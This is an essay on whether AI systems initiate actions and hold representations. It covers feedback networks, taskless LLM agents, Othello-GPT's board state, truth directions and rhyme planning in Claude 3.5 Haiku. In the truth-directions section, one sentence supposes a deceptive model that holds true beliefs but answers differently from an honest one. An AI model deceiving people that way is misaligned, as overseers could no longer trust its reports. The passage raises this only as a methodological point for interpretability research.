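Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, propose eight criteria for agency and argue that one of them is that a system must initiate its actions to some degree. If outside events fixed everything a system did, one could predict its behaviour from those events alone, and the system would only pass on causes from elsewhere. A boundary such as a skin or cell membrane keeps some influences out, but those that get through might still determine what the system does.

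They argue that living things avoid this problem because they are never idle. Circuits in most animals generate the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying without a stimulus for each step or stroke. In people, a task typically changes activity in the relevant brain areas by only 1 to 2 per cent of the background level. On their view, outside information guides activity already under way rather than driving it.

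This evidence makes it likely that most actions depend on more than the present stimulus, but an action can depend on an internal state without starting from one. A vending machine that needs two coins responds to the second only because it has registered the first, yet every sale still begins with a customer. The figure of 1 to 2 per cent is similarly limited, because it measures the size of the change in activity, not its effect. In the accumulator model, a small increase in activity can be enough to cause a movement.

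Potter and Mitchell's criterion therefore seems to contain two conditions. The first, which is easy to satisfy, is that an agent's internal state should affect how it responds. The second, stronger condition is that at least some of its actions should start without a present trigger. Self-initiated movements meet the second condition, as far as anyone can tell. Small artificial networks show what a system needs to meet it.

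### What a network does with no input

A feedforward network can produce an output without any input, but the output never varies. The threshold unit from earlier, with weights of 0.6 and a bias of −1, outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, because its sum is −1. If we change the bias to 0.2, the sum is 0.2 and the unit outputs 1. It will do so every time, because its standing structure determines the output. The same is true of a larger feedforward network, since the biases in each layer fix what the next layer receives.

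Feedback changes this. Suppose a single unit's only input is its own previous activation, multiplied by 2:

*x*(*t* + 1) = tanh(2*x*(*t*)).

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones so that they stay between −1 and 1. If the unit starts at 0.01 and receives no outside input, its activation goes to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 and, at the tenth step, 0.96, where it stays. Near zero, each step roughly doubles the activation, and the growth stops when the squeezing cancels the doubling.

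With a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, each step roughly halves the activation, and after ten steps only about 0.00001 is left. The weight thus determines whether a small disturbance grows or fades. Even with a weight of 2, a unit that starts at exactly zero stays there, because tanh(0) = 0. Something has to make the activation nonzero, such as noise, an earlier input or a nonzero initial value. The sign of that starting activation determines the sign of the final one, so a unit that starts at −0.01 ends up at −0.96.

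A value of 0.96 that never changes isn't much like behaviour. But two units can keep changing if one excites the other and the other inhibits it in return:

*x*(*t* + 1) = tanh(2*y*(*t*)) and *y*(*t* + 1) = tanh(−2*x*(*t*)).

If both start at 0.96, the pair goes to (0.96, −0.96), then (−0.96, −0.96), then (−0.96, 0.96), then back to (0.96, 0.96), and the cycle repeats for as long as the network runs. If *x* controlled a leg, moving it forward when positive and back when negative, the leg would swing forward for two time steps and back for two, with no stimulus to start each swing. The circuits that produce walking rhythms in animals are far more complicated, but they also don't need a separate trigger for every step.

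Larger recurrent networks can also reproduce stored patterns. *Memory replay in balanced recurrent networks* simulates a network whose connections link groups of neurons in a sequence. The groups sometimes become active in that order when the network receives no specific input. A random fluctuation determines when the replay starts, while the connections amplify that fluctuation and determine which sequence the network replays.

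### A language model with only a start token

A language model needs at least one token of input to run. The nearest equivalent to running it with no input is to give it only a start token, which marks the beginning of a text. Suppose for simplicity that only four tokens can come next, with probabilities of 0.4 for "The", 0.3 for "I", 0.2 for "Once" and 0.1 for "In". The program running the model draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.4 gives "The", one between 0.4 and 0.7 gives "I", and so on. If the draw is 0.65, the text begins with "I", and that word becomes part of the input to the next run.

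A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.2, the probability of "The" rises from 40 to 79 per cent, and that of "In" falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. At zero, by convention, the program always picks the most probable token. The model will then write the same text every time from the same start token, unless small numerical differences between runs change the result.

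This arrangement resembles the single unit with feedback. The start token corresponds to the initial state, the random draw to the noise, and the text to the loop that feeds each output back in. From the second word on, the model responds mainly to what it has already written.

The loop runs through a program outside the network, though. If that program stops, the model's activity stops too, whereas a brain remains active even when nobody is asking it anything. The system therefore has endogenous activity that continues from one run to the next only if we count that program as part of it.

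Maldonado, Concha-Miranda and Schwalm (2023), in *Autogenous cerebral processes*, suggest that natural and artificial intelligence probably differ because the brain can start processes of its own. Many current artificial systems may lack this ability, but the feedback unit shows that artificial networks can have it.

### Agents with no task

Companies and researchers now often run language models as agents, using a program called a scaffold that runs the model in a loop and lets it use tools. Normally a user gives the agent a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave the agents no task and ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The text an agent produced at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who only replied to messages.

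The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agents gave themselves projects. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with how ants find food, then designed an algorithm based on a "negative pheromone" that marks places to avoid. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and found four bugs by reasoning through the code, since it had no way to run it. In four other runs, the agents carried out small experiments on themselves. In the remaining seven, they reflected philosophically on their own nature.

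The patterns depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. If each run had been equally likely to fall into any of the three patterns, all three of a given model's runs would match one time in nine, and at least three of the six models would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. Szeider defined the patterns after observing the runs, so the result is less surprising than a 2 per cent chance would be. Still, differences between the models probably influenced what the agents worked on.

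It is less clear that the agents acted without outside influence. Their instructions allowed them to do what they wanted, but also described them as "designed for continuous exploration", explained that they existed in cycles, and told them to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that then explores, or reflects on existing in cycles, is partly following the prompt. The operator also influenced one of the Opus agents. When it asked about the "win condition" of their interaction, the operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent made the value of finite things the theme of its conclusion. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing and doesn't treat them as evidence of self-awareness.

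One of the self-experiments shows the difference between storing information and acting on it. An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, and it stored that prediction. When the cycle began, it read its notes about itself instead. It then said it had felt an "internal pull" to consult them. The same model generated this explanation, and the experiment did not test whether it was correct.

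### Starting the run and selecting the action

In Szeider's experiment, the scaffold started every cycle, so the agents didn't decide when to act, but they did have to come up with something to do. In the skip experiment, the instructions fixed the movement, and participants chose when to make it. "Self-initiated" can refer to choosing an action or choosing its timing, and a system may do one without the other.

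The distinction would also matter for a personal agent that acts without being asked. Suppose such an agent emails its user's landlord at seven in the morning about a broken boiler. The user didn't ask for the email, but a timer set for seven or a message from the plumber may have triggered it.

We can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If we move the timer from seven to eight and the same email goes out an hour later, the timer determined when the agent acted but not what it did. If we keep the timer at seven but replace the agent's note about the boiler with one about a birthday, and the agent sends a friend a greeting instead, the note explains the change in what it did. In Dretske's terms, the timer is a triggering cause. It doesn't make the action any less the agent's own, just as an alarm clock isn't responsible for what someone does after getting up.

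A timer could also be part of an agent's own plan. If the agent had set it the evening before, after reading about the boiler, even the timing would trace back to one of the agent's earlier states. This would resemble the case of the hidden node that kept itself on after a sensor switched it on.

Changing the notes doesn't show which activity inside the model selected the action, because the notes affect the output only through the activations that the model computes from them. Szeider recorded what the agents wrote and which tools they used, but not their activations. We therefore know that something about each model favoured projects or philosophy, but not which internal states led to the choice of ants over bees.

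### Whether an action needs a stimulus or a past

An action doesn't seem to need a present stimulus to trigger it. People skip, flies turn and the two-unit network cycles without one. The people and flies still received sensory input throughout, and a language model has to process some text in every run. But if the input stays the same while the behaviour changes, a change in the input can't explain the change in behaviour.

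These actions can still depend on past input. Maldonado and colleagues use dreams to explain the difference. What someone has seen can determine what they dream about, but it doesn't help set off the dream. They therefore define processes the brain starts by itself according to what drives them at the time, regardless of what shaped the brain beforehand.

Past input can affect a network's later activity by leaving behind an active state, as when an earlier input moves the feedback unit off zero, or by shaping the network's lasting structure through learning. In *Learning Shapes Spontaneous Activity Itinerating over Memorized States*, Kurikawa and Kaneko (2011) trained a simulated network to give particular outputs for particular inputs. The training also affected what the network did without input, when its activity moved among states it had memorised.

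A system can be active without any past input. If someone built the feedback unit, set its weight to 2 and started it at 0.01, its activation would grow. Evolution can likewise equip an animal with a rhythm it doesn't have to learn. But someone or something still had to produce the unit's weight and starting value, and actions that concern particular things usually depend on past input. The o3 agent could not have designed an algorithm based on ants if its training data had contained nothing about ants or algorithms.

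### Whether randomness makes an action one's own

Adding randomness is not enough to free a system whose actions are all determined by outside events. In the feedback unit, a random nudge of 0.01 sends the activity to 0.96, and one of −0.01 sends it to −0.96. Neither the unit nor anyone outside it chose the result. If someone outside had deliberately nudged the unit by the same amount, its activity from then on would have been exactly the same.

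Language models offer a similar test. Programs usually get their random numbers from a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that only looks random. Suppose we replaced this procedure with a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, and the new source happened to produce the same sequence. The model's activations and text would be identical. It would be odd to say that the text was the model's own only when the numbers came from the truly random source.

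Behaviour can also look spontaneous without any randomness. Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011), in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, trained a robot's neural network to imitate sequences of actions. The robot learned how likely one action was to follow another, then produced varied sequences of its own. The variety came from chaos, in which fixed rules amplify tiny differences until the result is hard to predict. Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015), in *Where's the Noise?*, found that a network with no random element developed much of the variability that researchers often attribute to noise in brains.

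Potter and Mitchell argue that indeterminacy is necessary for agency but not sufficient, since a system must also have the right organisation to make use of it. In their view, a higher-level cause, such as an agent's reasons, can make a difference only if the lowest-level physical state doesn't already fix what happens next. The robot isn't a counterexample, because their claim is about what agency requires, not what makes behaviour look spontaneous. But their argument assumes that a complete low-level cause rules out any causal role for a higher-level one. Yablo, and List and Menzies, gave reasons to reject that assumption, and if they are right, there is less reason to think agency requires indeterminacy.

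*From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) raises a problem for the accumulator model. If noise sets the moment when a person moves, by pushing activity across a threshold, it is hard to see what the person's decision contributes. Schurger and colleagues suggest an answer with the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. The person will probably take a sip eventually because they want the coffee, but that desire doesn't explain why they reached for it now and not half a second later. In the model, having the goal moves activity closer to the threshold and noise determines exactly when it crosses, so the person's reasons can explain the action even if only noise explains its precise timing.

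The agents without a task show that randomness in word choice can also be a poor guide to how varied a system's behaviour is. Szeider removed this randomness for GPT-5 and Grok 4, a model from xAI, by setting the temperature to zero. GPT-5 produced projects in all three runs, but Grok 4's three runs fell into three different patterns, perhaps because of the operator's replies or small numerical differences. Claude Opus 4.1 ran at 0.2, so its word choices were somewhat random, yet it produced philosophy every time.

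### Causes further back

Engineers trained the model, wrote the prompt and launched the program, but these outside causes don't by themselves show that these agents' actions aren't their own. By that standard, no human action would be a person's own either. A participant who skips a trial does so because of the instructions, the payments and years of learning about time and money. Bonicalzi and Haggard argue that it would be misleading to conclude that an action without a cue has no cause. Memories, goals and past rewards all limit what people do, and most voluntary actions also respond to something in the surroundings.

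Bonicalzi and Haggard propose a different test, based on how much of the information needed for an action the agent has to generate. They imagine Mary driving home. If the traffic light works, she can go when it turns green. If it is broken, she has to work out when to go from the other cars, the pedestrians and her experience as a driver. In both cases she has the same goal and outside causes influence her, but she generates more of the information she needs when the light is broken.

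By this standard, a participant who skipped voluntarily contributed more than one who waited for the red cross, even though both made the same movement. Likewise, an agent that has to find its own topic contributes more than one that receives a task, and it would contribute more still if its prompt didn't recommend exploration. The test allows an action to have outside causes, and it applies equally to people and machines. But it measures only how much a system adds to what it receives, and a random number generator also adds information that nobody gave it. The test must therefore also require that the added information come from states the system uses to guide its actions.

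## A network that plays Othello and the board it tracks

Testing whether a network uses an internal state is easier if we know in advance what that state should contain. Board games are convenient for this because the rules determine the position after any list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on Othello and asked whether it kept track of the board.

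Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the colours already on the board. For example, if a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, black can play on the empty square because doing so traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, that move would trap nothing along the row.

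### Learning from lists of moves

Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled at the start. During training it received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares were neighbours. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

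On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for the untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another model after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent. Memorised sequences can't explain that result, but the model might still have predicted legal moves from patterns in the lists of moves, without any record of the board.

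### Reading the board from the activations

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer. A nonlinear probe, which has its own hidden units, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer. Always guessing "empty" would have been wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

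*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself, rather than find one the model has already computed. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, although even a random network preserves some information about the moves. So the probe couldn't compute the board accurately on its own. But training might have put the information into a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model.

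### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the board to choose moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square, without changing the list of moves. If the model uses this board, it should predict moves that are legal on the edited board, even if they are illegal in the actual game.

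The researchers had to edit several layers, because later layers still receive information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after they repeated it in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes this to show that reading an internal board differs from controlling it. Reading the board may take only one layer, but controlling it may require changing more than one, because several layers build the board and use it at the same time.

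The researchers scored each edit by taking as many of the model's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions. Each illegal move included leaves out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least about 94 per cent of cases.

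In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach. The model's predictions averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. This is the study's most convincing result, because the model could not have seen these boards in training. Each edit left the input moves and the weights unchanged, so the change in the activations must have changed the predictions.

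### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's record of the board was essentially nonlinear, because linear probes had performed badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that those probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. A linear probe trained instead to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with only about 75 per cent for a linear probe for black and white.

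A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. Even if the network stores both values perfectly, a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum can separate the cases where they are equal from the cases where they differ. The network of sixteen facts needed hidden units for the same reason.

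A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t* itself. The worry about such probes was therefore partly right, because although the network kept track of the discs, the probe probably did some of the conversion from "mine" and "yours" to colours.

The new description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues steered the network by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer, and got an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

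The rules of Othello treat both players alike, so a model that predicts legal moves needs to know only which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. People watching a game would more naturally sort the discs into black and white, and Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe for colours might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board at all. A successful probe can also mislead, if the concept the researcher chose is only correlated with the one the network uses. Researchers still have reason to prefer some descriptions, because those descriptions need a simpler probe and lead to more successful edits.

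### What later studies confirm and dispute

The main finding of both studies has held up well in the several years since. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all seven had learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) examined models that had learned more than one version of the game. Editing the board in one version with another version's probe worked nearly as well as using its own, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the same editing test to a newer kind of probe.

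Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's accuracy the input alone could explain. Garg's baseline used information about which player had placed each disc but never worked out which discs had changed colour since. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. The useful measure is how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent, which is much better than guessing but worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks captures. For "mine" and "yours", the probe closed 92 per cent of the gap. Garg's result therefore strengthens the 2023 finding.

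How the network works out the board is more disputed. A person would usually update the whole board after each move, but an eight-layer transformer can't work through a long game one move at a time. Researchers have found that it uses many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that an earlier team had found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network presumably correct it.

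Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the position. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the description accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the outputs of these descriptions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons altogether.

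They also switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was specific to the pattern, but the move's probability usually stayed above that threshold, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, circuits that pass on changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow short rules.

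The editing experiments tested whether the network uses its record of the board, not how it produces that record, and later layers can use a record produced by a collection of local rules. Some people would say such a collection is too untidy to count as a model of the game, which seems right if a model has to contain the game's general rules. Local rules also give a reason to expect mistakes in unusual games. The edits to unreachable boards don't remove that worry, because the researchers supplied those boards instead of making the network work them out.

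The board explains only part of how the model chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, the model may find legal moves without representing every disc. Edits also worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the board still affected the moves. As with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, the model seems to have more than one way to reach the answer.

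### Whether the board state is a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. We need the last condition to explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb.

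The board state meets these conditions about as well as anything researchers have found in a network. Probes show that the model carries the information, and edits show that the model uses it. An edit can also make the model misrepresent the game, so that its activations stand for a disc that isn't there and its predictions go wrong as we would expect from that mistake. The errors the model makes without edits fit this pattern less well. Near the end of games, the probes became less accurate even though the model could often still find the legal moves.

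*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third condition. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention error. But as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes, information in Dretske's strict sense can't be false, so Harding's condition still helps to separate representing something from merely carrying information about it.

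A representation might still be too limited to resemble a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four requirements for a belief-like state, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what we read from the state should mostly be true, on questions where we would expect the system to be right.
- Coherence: the contents should be consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
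- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across different subjects.
- Use: the system should rely on the state in producing its output, in the way that a belief would guide it.

Othello-GPT's representation of the board does well on accuracy and use, but its coherence is harder to judge because a probe reads each square separately. If a probe is right about 99.6 per cent of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about 77 per cent of the time. The "mine" and "yours" description helps with uniformity, because the same directions work whichever player is about to move. But Herrmann and Levinstein mean uniformity across subjects, and Othello-GPT has only one, so it can't show much. The model can reasonably be said to represent the board, though calling that representation a set of beliefs is a stretch.

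### Directions for truth

Language models deal with many subjects, so researchers have looked for a more general state, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. If a model had and used such a direction, researchers might be able to tell from it which statements the model treats as true.

Early results were fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A probe that classifies "Paris is not the capital of France" as true is detecting something other than truth, perhaps how often the words occur together.

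In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions that carried over from one set of statements to another. Garg's comparison supports some of this evidence. Within a set of statements about which number is larger, wording alone predicted the right label 99 per cent of the time, so a high probe score there means little. But when Garg trained a baseline that also used only wording on statements about numbers and tested it on Spanish translations, it did no better than chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97 per cent.

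Other transfers failed, so the evidence for uniformity is mixed. In the smaller of two Llama-2 models, a probe trained on "larger than" statements was right about only 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements. This is far worse than guessing, so the probe had found a real pattern but applied it in reverse. In the larger model, the same test gave 55 per cent. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations, but less well to harder collections of questions.

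A deeper problem is that many other properties coincide with truth in any set of statements that researchers can check. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples are being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners. Accuracy and coherence can't rule these out. The choice between "black" and "mine" raised the same problem, but the Othello researchers could list the alternatives and knew which moves each edit should produce.

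Testing whether a model uses an internal representation is also harder when it represents truth than when it represents a board. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and asking what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using those activations as a belief. But how a system should act on a belief depends on its goals. A deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, but it would give different answers from an honest one. This problem doesn't arise for Othello-GPT because it has one known task.

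### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even a state that met all four requirements might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, rather than belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a climber who thinks a rope is probably sound may treat it as safe for tying up a tent but unsafe on a cliff. Her belief about the rope is the same in both places, but she accepts different things because the consequences of the rope failing are different.

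Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, cover many subjects and have to fit together to some extent. Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart. Doing so requires varying the evidence and the practical stakes to see which of them changes the state. They say that designing suitable data for a probe would be a research project in itself, and they want researchers to study how models behave across many contexts.

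*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some reason to think that probes can distinguish at least one kind of endorsement from truth. It looked at falsehoods that people in a past era believed, which a model might endorse while playing someone from that time. The direction that separated these from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. But the paper cautions that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than what the model believes.

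Friedman and Duede's objection seems right about the experiments so far, but it doesn't show that probes could never help. Researchers could give a language model the same evidence about a rope each time, vary only what depends on the rope, and check whether the reading along the truth direction changes. If it did, the state would look more like acceptance. Othello-GPT can't be tested this way because it has only one task and nothing is at stake in its moves.

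## A language model that chooses its rhyme before writing the line

A plan concerns something that hasn't happened yet, unlike Othello-GPT's internal board, which describes an existing position. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a plan in how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

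The researchers found that an important part of the process that produced "rabbit" took place before the line began. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could have started the line without planning an ending and found a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The researchers had expected this, and thought that features for the rhyme and features for the subject would combine at the end of the line.

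### Two candidate words at the line break

The opening line ends with a newline token, which marks the line break. On that token, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, though neither word was in the prompt. Features on the word "it" had activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which had then activated the features for "rabbit" and "habit".

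To test whether the candidates mattered, the researchers changed the features at the newline. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This affected the final word only when they did it at the newline. If adding the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green", it should have worked at other tokens too.

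The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. Without the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

The researchers then inserted "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" inserted, it wrote that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit".

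Neither word rhymes with "light", so the inserted word can override the rhyme. One of the paper's successful lines ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" features represent the animal as well as the word.

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their tools may miss some of the plans.

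### From a stand-in to the original model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind these results. The researchers first train a replacement model, a version of the original in which features that are easier to interpret replace the neurons. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises the replacement model for failing to reproduce the neurons' output and for using many features at once. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features out of 30 million are active on each token.

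The researchers then adapt the stand-in to a single prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position draws on the others, and add a correction for what the features did not reproduce. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this correction preserves the original neurons' output.

The researchers can then draw a graph of which features influence which. The strength of each link is the activation of the feature at its start multiplied by a weight. Suppose a "rabbit" feature becomes active when its total input is above 2. A rhyme feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and a carrot feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The total is 2.2, so the feature becomes active, though neither input was enough alone. Real graphs can have millions of links even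 for a short prompt, so a program removes the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model, as the researchers did with "rabbit" and "green".

The graph's reliability depends on how closely the stand-in copies the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the neurons' output with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, where zero would be a perfect copy. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best stand-in without corrections predicted the same next token as the original in half of cases. That test left out tokens the original had predicted with high confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. With corrections, the outputs match exactly, but only because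 the researchers have added back what the stand-in missed.

A more informative test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

The graph can also show too few steps. For an analogy about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that another version of the tool showed a path through seven Copenhagen features, which their preferred version collapsed into the first layer. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows the problem in a toy network whose true workings were known. There, the kind of stand-in Anthropic used could replace a long chain of steps with a sum of short routes and still match the network's behaviour.

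The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that later words drew on the newline but not why they did. Nobody can interpret the corrections. The graph also normally shows only active features, so it would omit a candidate rhyme that the network had completely suppressed.

These gaps matter less for the evidence that the state at the newline affects the ending. The researchers got that evidence by intervening on the original model, so it doesn't depend on the stand-in being a perfect copy. The steps from "it" through the rhyme features to "rabbit" are less certain. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so researchers outside Anthropic can now look for similar steps in other models.

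### What the planned word explains

In the Dallas example, the Texas features helped produce the next word, while the "rabbit" features help produce a word that comes after six others. The "rabbit" features are active only at the newline, but later positions can draw on the newline's activations through attention. Those activations depend only on the text up to the newline, so they stay the same whatever the model writes next. In this respect, the state is more like a written note than a thought someone keeps in mind.

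The planned word explains why the second line contains a comparison, which the prompt alone does not. Changing that word while keeping the prompt and weights fixed changes the line. But the prompt still started the process, because it contained the request for a couplet and the line to rhyme with. The planned word is therefore a stage between the triggering cause and the output, like the Texas features, rather than endogenous activity.

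### Planning in other models

*What's the Plan?* (2026) compares planning across a wider range of language models, using much simpler techniques than circuit tracing. In these models, steering could change the rhyme, for example to words ending in "-ight", or the answer to a question, such as "whale". Planning of this kind is therefore probably not unique to Claude. The paper also points out that rhyming requires only limited planning, since relatively simple programs had already succeeded at generating poetry.

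Lindsey and colleagues also describe earlier evidence of planning in other systems. One chess-playing network represented good future moves, and these representations influenced its current move. In language models, activity at the break between two paragraphs carried information about the topics of later paragraphs. The chess result is better evidence, because information about a later topic could be present without affecting what the model writes.

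Other work that Lindsey and colleagues cite found no evidence of planning in small models and only tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead. These negative results are hard to interpret, because a method can miss a plan that is there. They are still a reason not to assume that every model that writes a good rhyme has planned it.

### Whether the planned word is an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams takes up this question in *Intention-like representations in language models?*. The abstract, in PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, describes the result as mixed. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to match what is in the fridge, whereas the intention leads the person to change it. Williams doubts that the question about language models has a clean yes-or-no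 answer, because an intention may be a cluster of features that a state can have to varying degrees.

Friedman and Duede report the five conditions that Williams uses:

- Directive function: the state has the function of making the world match its content.
- Distant outcomes: it can concern something well in the future.
- Abstraction: its content can be general enough to be satisfied in many ways.
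- Commitment: it fits with other intentions, ends deliberation and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: it is a core part of a wider system of plans.

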